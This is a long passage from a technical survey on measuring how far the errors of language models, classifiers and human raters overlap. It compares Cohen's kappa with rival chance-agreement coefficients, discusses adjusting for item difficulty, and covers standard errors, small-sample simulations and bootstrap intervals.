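If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and two programs written by the different methods would fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming this for a real system, but they expect using different methods to help even when the covariance is positive. A model and a person are like two programs written by different methods, and the items that are hard for one need not be hard for the other.

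Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simulated anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

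More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight programs failed together on two of them. The reported test statistic implies that about 126 tests would have had more than one failure if the programs had failed independently. Like the expected overlap, that figure assumes that each program's chance of failing is the same on every test.

Their counts can also be used to calculate κ for individual pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California 936 times. By chance, both would be expected to fail on the same input less than once in a million tests, but the California program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed. This gives a κ of about 0.51.

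Shared mistakes in the code explained only some of the overlap. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* examined 20 redundant programs and found that conceptually unrelated errors can also cause coincident failures.

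Littlewood and colleagues report that systems that took a majority vote of three of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were still, on average, ten times as reliable as single programs, though some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

### Repeated answers to Fermi questions

Language models can answer the same question many times, so researchers can separate shared difficulty from links within an item. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) did this with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 529 questions about 350 times each. The study measured errors in orders of magnitude, so it used ordinary correlations instead of κ.

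The answers came from teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for the question and the experimental run, the remaining errors of two teammates had correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, as independent sampling should produce. When they subtracted only the question's average, one model's correlation rose to 0.65. This reflects a real within-item link, because some of that model's runs used a different prompt and teammates shared their prompt's effect on the answers.

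Across questions, by contrast, the average errors of two *different* models had a correlation of 0.83. Questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, but measures less sensitive to them still gave about 0.65, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

For a typical model, differences between questions accounted for 91% of the variance in error. Averaging removes only the rest, so the median reduction in error from using a team of 30 copies instead of one was 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The models were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger models.

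Fortuna and Bertalanič do not determine what causes the shared errors. The models may have learned from similar text, the questions may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them changed the results little. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

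The study also shows that "difficulty" can include the effects of a shared source of error. Models that run separately have no within-item link, apart from things like a common prompt, so nearly all of their dependence appears as shared difficulty. If two models learned the same false fact from the same web page, the question about it is hard for both of them, and the covariance formula has no separate term for the web page's effect.

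### Whether difficulty should count

Whether the κ of 0.33 in the coin-flip example is a mistake depends on what one wants to know.

Vision researchers often want to know whether the images that are hard for people are also hard for a model. For that question, the 0.33 produced by shared difficulty is the right answer, and subtracting it would remove what they set out to measure.

Someone looking for a particular cause of shared errors, such as common training data, has the opposite problem. The two coin flippers share no such cause, so 0.33 is a false alarm and item difficulty is a confounder. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* to studies that find language models agreeing "too much". Models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than the simple chance baseline predicts, even if they don't depend on each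 other in any more meaningful way.

For redundancy, the source of the overlap makes no difference, because a backup that fails at the same moment as the main system is useless. The two coin flippers fail together on 12.5% of the items, twice the 6.25% expected under independence. Knight and Leveson wrote that operationally "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". An adjustment that brings κ down to zero would make the backup look better than it is.

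The cause of shared errors also matters to anyone who wants to improve redundancy. Adding more copies of the same model barely helped on the Fermi questions. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no combination significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

### Baselines that allow for difficulty

A simple way to adjust for difficulty is to compute κ separately on items of similar difficulty, or to leave out the easiest and hardest items. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) left out the easiest and hardest ImageNet photographs. Before this, κ was around 0.7 between networks that differed in architecture, training method or random seed. In a separate set of eleven very different models, at least ten were right on 46.0% of the images and at least ten were wrong on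 11.5%. When they removed the extreme images, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero.

They concluded that the images had caused the agreement and had hidden real differences between the networks. Independent evidence also supports a role for the images. People who saw two photographs could pick the one that networks found easier 81% of the time, so people can at least partly see which images are difficult for networks.

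However, the networks' own results determined which images to remove. With only two equally accurate networks, removing every image that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements, and κ would be −1. Meding and colleagues point out that a pair can still agree or disagree on the images that remain, but removing unanimous images lowers κ regardless of why the networks were unanimous. It would be safer to sort the images with one set of networks and compute κ for another.

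Matching on difficulty has a similar drawback. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of multilingual language models, compares shared wrong answers with other answers to equally hard questions. It treats the adjusted result as a lower bound because its measure of difficulty contains part of the correctness signal being tested.

Another approach keeps all the items and gives each one its own baseline. The two systems' success rates on each item, uᵢ and vᵢ, are estimated from other systems, and the expected overlap is the average of uᵢvᵢ + (1 − uᵢ)(1 − vᵢ). In the coin-flip example this is 100% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, so the expected overlap is 75%, the same as the observed overlap, and the adjusted κ is 0. The estimate has to exclude the two systems being compared, because their own agreement would raise the baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts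 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) does this for shared wrong answers, estimating the baseline for each pair from the other 36 of its 38 models.

Estimating each item's difficulty directly from the success rates of only a few other systems inflates the expected overlap, because a hard item will sometimes look easy or impossible by luck. With four other systems, the two coin flippers would be expected to overlap on about 81% of items, and their adjusted κ would be −0.33. Counting how often two *different* outside systems overlap on each item avoids this bias.

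Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and ability together. Jo and colleagues use the form

P(system j is right on item i) = Φ(sᵢtⱼ + dᵢ),

where tⱼ is the system's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, sᵢ is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They subtract the fitted probability from each result and correlate what is left. On two large collections of results, from 72 and 451 language models, allowing difficulty to vary greatly reduced the excess correlation. Some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

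Fitting each item's difficulty is enough to explain a slightly negative average correlation. It makes the residuals on each item sum to roughly zero across the systems, which pushes their average correlation towards −1/(n − 1) for n systems. That is about −0.01 for 72 models and −0.5 for three.

The larger problem is that "difficulty" means difficulty for the systems in the sample. When Jo and colleagues fitted the model to OpenAI's language models alone, the correlations among them fell to the level of noise, then reappeared as more varied models were added. The same thing happened with 40 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes. If every system in the sample fails on the same items because of a shared weakness, the model attributes those errors to difficulty, which leaves no correlation among the systems. Jo and colleagues could not determine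 whether the 72 language models had little in common beyond difficulty, or had so much in common that the adjustment hid it.

Making the model of difficulty more flexible does not solve the problem, because a flexible enough model can remove any dependence between systems, even dependence caused by copying. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of results among n systems, the items can be divided into at most 2ⁿ types so that the systems are independent within each type. One way is to give every combination of right and wrong answers its own type, so that each system is either always right or always wrong within a type.

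## Rival definitions of chance agreement

κ measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds what they would show if they labelled the items independently, each at their own rates. That is only one definition of chance. Statisticians have proposed several others, often because κ can be low for raters who give the same label nearly every time. Two of the best-known alternatives, S and AC1, avoid that result for people who label data. On correctness vectors, however, they give a high score to any two accurate systems, whether or not their errors are related.

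### One formula, several random raters

The main coefficients all fit one formula:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

Aₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items that the raters label the same way, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in Aₑ, which depends on how one assumes raters would label items without looking at them. In the table, k is the number of labels, p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' rates of using a label, p̄ is that rate averaged over all raters, and Σ sums over the labels.

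| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Imagined random rater | Designs it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/k | Uses every label equally often | Two raters, unordered labels; later versions allow more raters |
| Scott's π | Σ p̄² | Draws labels at the pooled rates | Two interchangeable raters |
| Cohen's κ | Σ p₁p₂ | Draws labels at his or her own rates | Two particular raters who both rate every item; a weighted version for ordered labels |
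| Fleiss' κ | Σ p̄² | Draws labels at the pooled rates | A fixed number of ratings per item, possibly from different people |
| Krippendorff's α | Σ p̄², with a small-sample correction | Draws from the pile of all labels actually used | Several raters, missing ratings, ordered or numerical labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Σ p̄(1 − p̄) / (k − 1) | Knows some answers and guesses the rest at random | Several raters; a weighted version, AC2, for ordered labels |

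With two labels, S is 2Aₒ − 1. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis of Nominal-Scale* (Gwet, 2018) lists five groups of researchers who arrived at this version independently between 1945 and 1979. In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin gave it another name, PABAK, for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa".

Scott objected in 1955 that adding labels nobody uses raises S. Two raters who agree on 90% of items score 0.80 with two labels. If the scheme had eight more labels that neither rater chose, the same ratings would score 0.89.

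Scott's π and Cohen's κ avoid this by estimating chance agreement from how often the raters used each label. Artstein and Poesio interpret chance agreement in π as the probability that two arbitrary coders would agree, and in κ as the probability that these two particular coders would. π is never higher than κ, and the two are equal when both raters use the labels at the same rates. For the 100 utterances in the first section, on which two coders agreed 70 times, S is 0.40, π is 0.34, κ is 0.35 and AC1 is 0.45.

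Despite its name, Fleiss' κ extends Scott's π, rather than Cohen's κ, to more than two raters. It scores each item by the share of rater pairs that agree. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes one third. Because the chance term pools everyone's labels, the calculation doesn't require knowing who gave which label, and different people can rate different items. Gwet warns that using different raters for different items makes the estimate less precise, so the standard error has to allow for how raters were assigned to items.

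Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two ratings drawn from all the ratings. The researcher chooses the distances. If all different labels are equally far apart and no ratings are missing, α is almost the same as Fleiss' κ. With two raters and 100 items, the small-sample correction raises expected disagreement by a factor of only 200/199. When ratings are missing, α uses the remaining pairs and ignores items with a single rating.

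Distances between labels matter when some disagreements are worse than others. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which coders label 100 utterances as statements, requests for information, or checks. They treat a check as halfway between the other two. The coders disagree on 12 utterances, but six of these disagreements are between a request and a check, so they count half. This makes Dₒ 0.09 instead of 0.12. α and Cohen's weighted κ are both 0.82, compared with 0.80 for ordinary κ. Such weights make no difference for correctness vectors, which contain only ones and zeros.

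AC1 has the most elaborate account of guessing. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, imagines a rater who knows the right label for some items and tosses a fair coin for the others. Two raters agree by chance when they give the same label and at least one of them guessed. With two labels, a guess leads to agreement half the time, so

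Aₑ = ½ × P(at least one rater guesses).

Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates the probability of a guess by 4p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the pooled rate of one of the two labels. This estimate is 1 when the labels are equally common and close to 0 when one dominates. The expected agreement is then 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is at most one half. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on the paradoxes of κ, notes that this limit holds even if some raters label completely at random.

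The approximation treats an even split between labels as a sign of guessing, but raters who never guess will also produce one if half the items belong to each category.

### High agreement with a low κ

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two apparent paradoxes of κ in 1990. Each row below describes two raters who answered yes or no on 100 items. The first two rows show the prevalence paradox, and the last two show the bias paradox.

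| Both yes / only first / only second / both no | Agreement | S | π | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 5 / 5 / 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 45 / 15 / 25 / 15 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 25 / 35 / 5 / 35 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In each of the first two rows, the raters disagree on 10 of 100 items, but κ falls from 0.80 in the first row to 0.44 in the second, where 90% of the labels are yes. Chance agreement is 50% in the first row and 82% in the second, so the same 90% agreement exceeds chance by much less. Researchers who compare AI judges with human annotators face the same problem when one verdict is much more common than the other.

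Gwet considers the low values a defect of the statistic. He assumes two raters who make mistakes independently and are equally accurate on positive and negative items. Their rate of agreement doesn't depend on the proportion of items that are positive, but κ does. If both raters are 95% accurate, they agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence. But κ falls from 0.81 when half the items are positive to 0.45 when 95% are and 0.14 when 99% are, even though the raters are just as accurate.

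κ's defenders can answer with the same example. When 99% of the items are positive, about 84% of the "no" labels from each rater are wrong, because mistakes on the many positive items far outnumber correct answers on the few negative ones. Anyone who wanted to find the negative items would get little help from these labels. A κ of 0.14 describes that situation better than an agreement of 90.5% does.

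*A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* makes a related case for epidemiology, where errors in classifying people, for instance as exposed or not exposed to a hazard, weaken the measured link between exposure and disease. The paper relates κ to the size of this distortion and concludes that under certain circumstances κ indicates the measurement's validity as well as its reliability. In such cases, κ's dependence on prevalence is informative.

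Gwet's own example of the paradox is more extreme. Two raters classify 125 people and both answer "positive" for 118 of them. They disagree on the other seven, with one rater answering "negative" for five and the other for two. Agreement is 94.4%, π is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet finds the low value of π difficult to justify. But every time one rater gave a negative label, the other gave a positive one, so the data contain no evidence that they recognize the same negative cases. They may be excellent raters who happened to see almost no negative cases, or they may be unable to detect them. An AC1 of 0.94 makes the first explanation look much better supported than it is.

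Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1 on more general grounds. AC1's chance term, 2p̄(1 − p̄), is the probability that two independent raters with the same rates will disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they call counterintuitive. This is why AC1 rises as one label becomes more common, while κ falls. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, so they never both say no. Their AC1 is still 0.76, while κ is −0.11.

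Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation in which 95% of cases are positive and raters are always right unless they guess. He removes the cases on which the raters agreed by chance and defines true reliability as the share of the remaining cases on which both were certain. When each rater guessed on 5% of cases, true reliability was 0.95. Over 500 samples of 100 cases, κ was on average 35% too low and AC1 less than 1% too low.

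Vach and Gerke reply that this definition of true reliability comes from the framework Gwet used to derive AC1, so AC1 should be expected to come closest to it. They are right, and the simulation is best read as a check that the approximation works if raters behave as Gwet assumes. Even under that assumption, AC1 does no better than S when half the cases are positive. Both can then be about 0.17 below the true value if raters guess on roughly a third of cases.

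With only two labels, S is the percentage of agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings instead. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yes labels from both raters. In the table 85/5/5/5, agreement is 170/180, or 94%, for yes and 10/20, or 50%, for no. In the balanced table, it is 90% for both. The two percentages show where the raters disagree, which a single number such as κ or AC1 cannot show.

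### Different rates and a higher κ

The last two rows of the table show the bias paradox, where "bias" means that the raters use the labels at different rates. In the first, 45/15/25/15, the raters say yes to 60 and 70 items. In the second, 25/35/5/35, they say yes to 60 and 30. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but κ is twice as high for the pair whose rates are further apart.

Some algebra separates the two effects. Let u be the share of items on which both raters say yes minus the share on which both say no, and let g be the difference between their rates of saying yes. For two labels,

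π = (S − u²) / (1 − u²)

κ = (S − u² + g²) / (1 − u² + g²)

AC1 = (S + u²) / (1 + u²).

At a given level of agreement, a more uneven split between the labels lowers π and κ but raises AC1. A larger gap between the rates at which the raters use each label raises κ but leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

In the example, κ rises from 0.13 to 0.26, but the gap explains less than half of this increase. The labels are also more evenly balanced in the second table, and that alone raises π, which does not reward different rates, from 0.12 to 0.19.

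The second pair's labels are also more closely related. In the first table, the second rater says yes to 75% of the items the first rater accepted and to 62.5% of those the first rater rejected. In the second table, these shares are 42% and 12.5%. The odds ratio is 1.8 in the first table and 5 in the second. The raters in the second pair may have similar ideas of what counts as a yes, with one requiring much stronger evidence.

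Artstein and Poesio also consider the paradox less serious than it sounds. κ counts part of the disagreement caused by different rates as expected by chance. They advise choosing between π and κ according to the question, regardless of how far apart the rates are. If the aim is to learn whether other coders could reproduce the labels, the difference in rates is a failure of reliability and π is the better choice.

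### Informedness

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, proposes a different measure for classifiers. Informedness treats one set of labels as the reference:

informedness = P(yes | reference yes) − P(yes | reference no).

Informedness is 0 for a classifier that ignores the items and 1 for a perfect one. Powers interprets it as the share of decisions that are informed rather than guessed.

One of his calculations shows why the choice matters. Suppose 80% of items are positive, and a classifier makes an informed, correct decision 15% of the time and otherwise guesses, labelling one item in five positive. Informedness is 0.15, the share of informed decisions. κ is only 0.08 and π is −0.17, because the classifier labels far fewer items positive than it should.

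Informedness doesn't depend on prevalence if the reference is the truth and the classifier's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same. Each of the 95% accurate raters in the earlier example has an informedness of 0.90 whether 50% or 99% of the items are positive. But informedness does depend on prevalence if the reference is another fallible rater. In the table 85/5/5/5, it is 85/90 − 5/10, or 0.44, the same as κ. Informedness therefore doesn't resolve the prevalence paradox when two raters have equal standing. For that situation Powers recommends the Matthews correlation, which for two labels is the φ of the second section and is also 0.44 here.

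For correctness vectors, informedness is the same quantity as the copied share. In the earlier example of a person and a model, it is 0.15 with the person's record as the reference and 0.58 with the model's. So Powers's interpretation of informed and random decisions is close to the copy model of Klein and colleagues, although he reached it through the theory of betting odds.

### Accuracy in the place of prevalence

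For correctness vectors, accuracy is the equivalent of prevalence. Two systems with 95% accuracy and independent errors have a κ of 0, but their S is 0.81 and their AC1 is 0.90.

For any two independent systems, S equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), so it depends only on their accuracies, p₁ and p₂. If people are 90% accurate and a model's errors are unrelated to theirs, S is 0.16 for a model that is 60% accurate and 0.72 for one that is 95% accurate. A researcher who used S to measure similarity to people would conclude that the more accurate model was far more human-like.

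The two coefficients can even put pairs in the wrong order:

| Pair | Observed overlap | κ | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% each, independent errors | 62.5% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 75% each, 20 of 25 failures shared | 90% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 95% each, independent errors | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 95% each, no failures shared | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both S and AC1 are higher for the unrelated systems with 95% accuracy than for the systems with 75% accuracy that share four fifths of their failures. At 95% accuracy, AC1 ranges only from 0.89, when the systems never fail together, to 1, when they always do.

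S and AC1 can still suit annotation. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time and err independently produce good labels, so a project manager has reason to want a high score. But someone measuring error overlap already knows that both systems are accurate and wants to know what else they have in common, so they have to subtract the high baseline that κ's critics complain about.

On a task with two possible answers, S always has the same value whether it is computed from labels or from correctness, unlike κ. S therefore can't distinguish shared correct labels from shared mistakes.

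π has another drawback for error overlap, which appears when accuracies differ. Two independent systems at 95% and 60% have a κ of 0 but a π of −0.18, because π counts the accuracy mismatch as disagreement. Krippendorff's α gives almost the same result. The effect shrinks in larger groups. For r independent systems, Fleiss' κ equals

−Var(p) / [(r − 1) p̄(1 − p̄)],

where Var(p) is the variance of their accuracies and p̄ their average accuracy. With five systems at 95% and five at 60%, this is only −0.02. Fleiss' κ can therefore summarize shared errors in a large group, although a single figure hides which pairs share them.

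Of the coefficients discussed here, only κ, φ and informedness, when defined, are always 0 if errors are independent. All three have the covariance of the correctness vectors in the numerator. CAPA, which compares language models' answer probabilities, uses its own model of chance.

### Verbal labels for κ

Many researchers describe κ values using the labels of Landis and Koch. Negative values are "poor". From 0 to 1, the label changes every 0.2, from "slight" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect".

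Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics* notes, but recommended them as a useful guideline. Many researchers have since applied them to coefficients for which they were never intended. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability coefficients* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) used them for AC1 in a study of psychiatric diagnoses. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire in the national Norwegian Tonsil Surgery Register* describes κ as "artificially reduced" by unbalanced prevalence and relies on AC1 where the two differ, but uses the same labels to interpret both.

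Vach and Gerke argue against this practice because AC1 is usually higher than κ, and often much higher. For the table 85/5/5/5, agreement is "moderate" by κ, "substantial" by S and "almost perfect" by AC1, so a researcher could raise the verdict by two grades by switching from κ to AC1 on the same ratings.

The labels also don't account for sampling error. Gwet's 2018 paper compares two coefficients of 0.67, one with a standard error of 0.15 and the other with 0.04. Both are "substantial" on the usual reading. Gwet proposes choosing the highest category such that the true value has at least a 95% probability of being in that category or above. The first coefficient is then only "moderate", while the second remains "substantial". This rule accounts for imprecision but keeps the arbitrary boundaries between categories.

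The verbal labels for kappa are misleading when it measures error overlap. An engineer wants "poor" agreement between a main system and its backup, because "almost perfect" agreement means that the backup fails whenever the main system does. Two systems at 95% accuracy that never fail together would be rated "poor". For a model compared with people, the useful reference is the human-to-human ceiling. If that is only 0.40, a model that reaches 0.38 is about as consistent with people as they are with each other, which the label "fair" does not convey.

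## Simulations of small samples

A model's κ of 0.38 can be compared with a human ceiling of 0.40 only if both estimates are precise, and with a few hundred items they often aren't. κ depends heavily on the items that both systems get wrong, and there are few of these when the systems are accurate.

Suppose two systems are each 95% accurate and their true κ, the value an unlimited number of items would give, is 0.3. On a test of 160 items, each makes about 8 errors, and they share about 2.7 of them on average, compared with the 0.4 expected by chance. If both make exactly 8 errors, κ equals (shared errors − 0.4)/7.6, so each additional shared error raises it by 0.13. The possible values are then −0.05, 0.08, 0.21, 0.34 and so on, which do not include the true value. About 7% of these 160-item tests contain no shared errors, which makes κ zero or negative.

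### The standard error and its correction

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample of items to another. Cohen's 1960 paper gave this formula for κ:

standard error = √[observed overlap × (1 − observed overlap) / n] / (1 − expected overlap).

The expected overlap is computed from the same answers as the observed overlap, so the two vary together. Cohen's original formula for the standard error of kappa instead treats the expected overlap as a known constant. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a correction in 1969.

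One way to write the corrected version gives every item a value w that depends on its cell in the four-cell table:

| Item | w |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 − (1 − κ)(p₁ + p₂) |
| Both wrong | 1 − (1 − κ)(q₁ + q₂) |
| Only first right | −(1 − κ)(p₂ + q₁) |
| Only second right | −(1 − κ)(p₁ + q₂) |

The standard error is the standard deviation of w across items, divided by (1 − expected overlap) × √n. In the example it is 0.157, whereas Cohen's original formula gives 0.207. For an estimate of 0.3, the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) would run from about −0.01 to 0.61.

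The values of w also show that three quarters of the variance comes from the 1.7% of items that both systems get wrong. The 92% that both get right contribute almost nothing.

If the two accuracies are equal, the squared standard error simplifies to Q/n, where

Q = (1 − κ)[(1 − κ)(1 − 2κ) + κ(2 − κ)/(2pq)].

*Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (Cantor, 1996) tabulates Q for many combinations of κ and the two raters' rates, including unequal rates. When accuracy is high, the 2pq term dominates, so the precision of κ depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of items.

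Under independence, Q is 1 for any two systems with equal accuracy, so the standard error with 160 items is 0.079. Cohen's formula gives the same value when both systems are 50% accurate, but at 95% it gives 0.244, about three times the correct value. A researcher using it could dismiss a substantial overlap between the errors of two accurate systems as noise.

Geirhos and colleagues complained in 2020 that many publications still used the old formula, including influential ones such as McHugh's 2012 article on the kappa statistic and Bland's textbook of medical statistics.

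The corrected formula is an approximation for large samples. Gwet simulated studies with 10 to 50 subjects, in which two raters chosen at random from a group of three or five rated each subject. The 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true coefficient about 80% of the time in the smallest samples and 93% in the larger ones. When two systems are both accurate, κ also moves only in large steps and cannot fall far below zero, so a symmetric interval fits poorly.

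### Independent observers and 160 trials

Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know how far κ strays from zero when two observers have nothing in common. No formula gave them an interval for κ at a given expected overlap, so they simulated one:

1. They chose a pair of accuracies from a grid of 4,200 by 4,200 values, with two thirds of the values in the top and bottom 15% of the range, where κ is least stable.
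2. They generated 160 right-or-wrong results for each observer, independently of the other's.
3. They computed the observed overlap, the expected overlap and κ, and did this five times for every pair of accuracies.
4. They grouped the results by expected overlap in steps of one percentage point and took the central 95% of the κ values in each group.

The caption of their main figure lists 100,000 experiments. According to the supplement, they simulated 88.2 million and plotted a random sample of 100,000. They repeated the simulations with 1,280 trials.

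The result is a band around zero, and a pair inside it could easily have independent errors. The band does not give an interval for a pair whose errors are related.

Grouping by expected overlap also mixes pairs with different standard errors. A pair of systems that are both 71% accurate has an expected overlap of about 59%, and so does a pair with accuracies of 95% and 60%. With 160 items and independent errors, the corrected standard error is 0.079 for the first pair and 0.041 for the second. A single band for both pairs is therefore too narrow for the first or too wide for the second. Simulating each pair at its own accuracies avoids this problem.

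### How wide the intervals are

Klein and colleagues simulated systems that share errors. They used their copy model, with a copied share of one half, to generate pairs of systems with equal accuracies and a true κ of 0.5. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of accuracy and number of trials.

The intervals shrank slowly as the number of trials grew. With 400 trials, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 units of κ wide, and it was wider for systems with near-perfect or very low accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that 0.2 is roughly the gap that earlier work had found between people and machines.

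The corrected standard error gives similar figures. These are the approximate widths of a 95% interval when κ is 0.5 and both systems have the accuracy shown:

| Accuracy of both systems | 160 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Halving the width takes four times as many items. At 99% accuracy, even 1,000 items leave an interval more than half a unit wide.

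Two details of the simulation probably make it slightly optimistic. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the second system copies exactly half of the results in every run. In a real sample that share would vary, and holding it fixed narrows the interval for 75% accuracy and 400 trials from about 0.20 to 0.17. They also report that intervals are widest when the true κ is 0.5. In Cantor's figures, the widest point is lower, at a κ of 0.37 for two systems with 90% accuracy, 0.19 at 70% and zero at 50%. Intervals there are only slightly wider than at a κ of 0.5 when accuracy is 90%, but about 15% wider when it is 50%.

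### Downward bias

In the same simulations, κ was too low on average when there were few trials and accuracy was near 0% or 100%. This happened because κ is zero whenever exactly one system is perfect, an edge case described in the second section. A system that rarely makes errors may make none in a short test, and the resulting zeros pull the average down. The same happens when a system that is nearly always wrong gets nothing right.

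When exactly one of two systems makes no errors on a test, κ is automatically zero, and when neither makes any, κ is undefined. How often this happens depends on the expected number of errors. For two systems at 95% accuracy with a true κ of 0.5, a 20-item test gives an automatic zero 28% of the time and an undefined κ 22% of the time. With 160 items, both outcomes almost disappear at 95% accuracy, but at 99% accuracy 22% of samples still give an automatic zero and 9% give an undefined κ. Analysts have to decide how to handle the undefined samples and should report how many there were.

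A second, much smaller bias comes from the estimate of expected overlap. If two systems share errors, a sample that happens to be easy for one tends to be easy for the other, so the product of their measured accuracies is, on average, slightly higher than the product of their true accuracies. This inflates the expected overlap and lowers κ.

Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández (2024), in *Estimators of various kappa coefficients*, replace the estimate of chance agreement with an unbiased one. For Cohen's κ, the correction amounts to

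corrected κ = nκ / (n − 1 + κ).

*Estimators of different delta coefficients* (2026) concludes that the adjustment matters only in small samples, such as 30 items or fewer. In one of its examples, with 30 subjects, κ rises from 0.197 to 0.202. In another, with 100 subjects, κ rises from 0.676 to 0.679. For 160 items and a κ of 0.3, the change is about 0.001, which is negligible compared with a standard error of 0.157.

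The correction can't fix the edge cases, because it multiplies κ and a κ of zero stays zero. It also leaves some bias, since κ is a ratio. *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains, for a related coefficient, that the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, and that computing the numerator and denominator from the same data adds to the problem. This bias shrinks roughly as 1/n, faster than the standard error.

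Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández also checked the standard error for their correction in *New variances for various kappa coefficients* (2024). They drew 10,000 samples in each of 24 settings, with 10 to 100 items and a true κ of about 0.4 or 0.8. The formula underestimated the variance by about 7% on average, and most of the shortfall came from the smallest samples.

### A bootstrap over items

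The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of κ without a formula, by treating the items in hand as a stand-in for all the items that could have been used. Klein and colleagues recommend this version:

1. List the items with both systems' results for each, and keep the two results together throughout.
2. Draw n items from the list with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
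3. Compute both accuracies, the expected overlap and κ from the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the κ values as the ends of the 95% interval.

The expected overlap has to be recomputed in every draw. Computing it once and reusing it repeats Cohen's mistake, and in the opening example would raise the standard error from about 0.157 back to 0.207. If the published score is an average over several people or conditions, the whole average has to be recomputed in each draw.

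A bootstrap resample cannot contain shared errors that the original sample lacks. In about 7% of samples from the opening example, the two systems share no errors, so κ is zero or negative in every resample and the interval lies entirely below the true value of 0.3. Those samples alone make a nominal 95% interval miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because the original test had too few errors.

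### A test against independence

A researcher may only want to know whether two systems overlap more than independent ones would. The test that Klein and colleagues propose simulates independent systems and allows for the fact that their accuracies are uncertain:

1. For each system, draw a plausible accuracy from a beta distribution based on its numbers of right and wrong answers.
2. Simulate n results for each system at those accuracies, independently of each other.
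3. Compute κ.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of simulated κ values at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The beta distribution describes which accuracies are compatible with the record. Klein and colleagues say they assume all accuracies are equally plausible beforehand, which gives Beta(right + 1, wrong + 1), but their printed formula omits the +1 terms. The omission makes little difference for a system with dozens of errors, but for a system with none, the formula defines a proper distribution only if the +1 terms are included.

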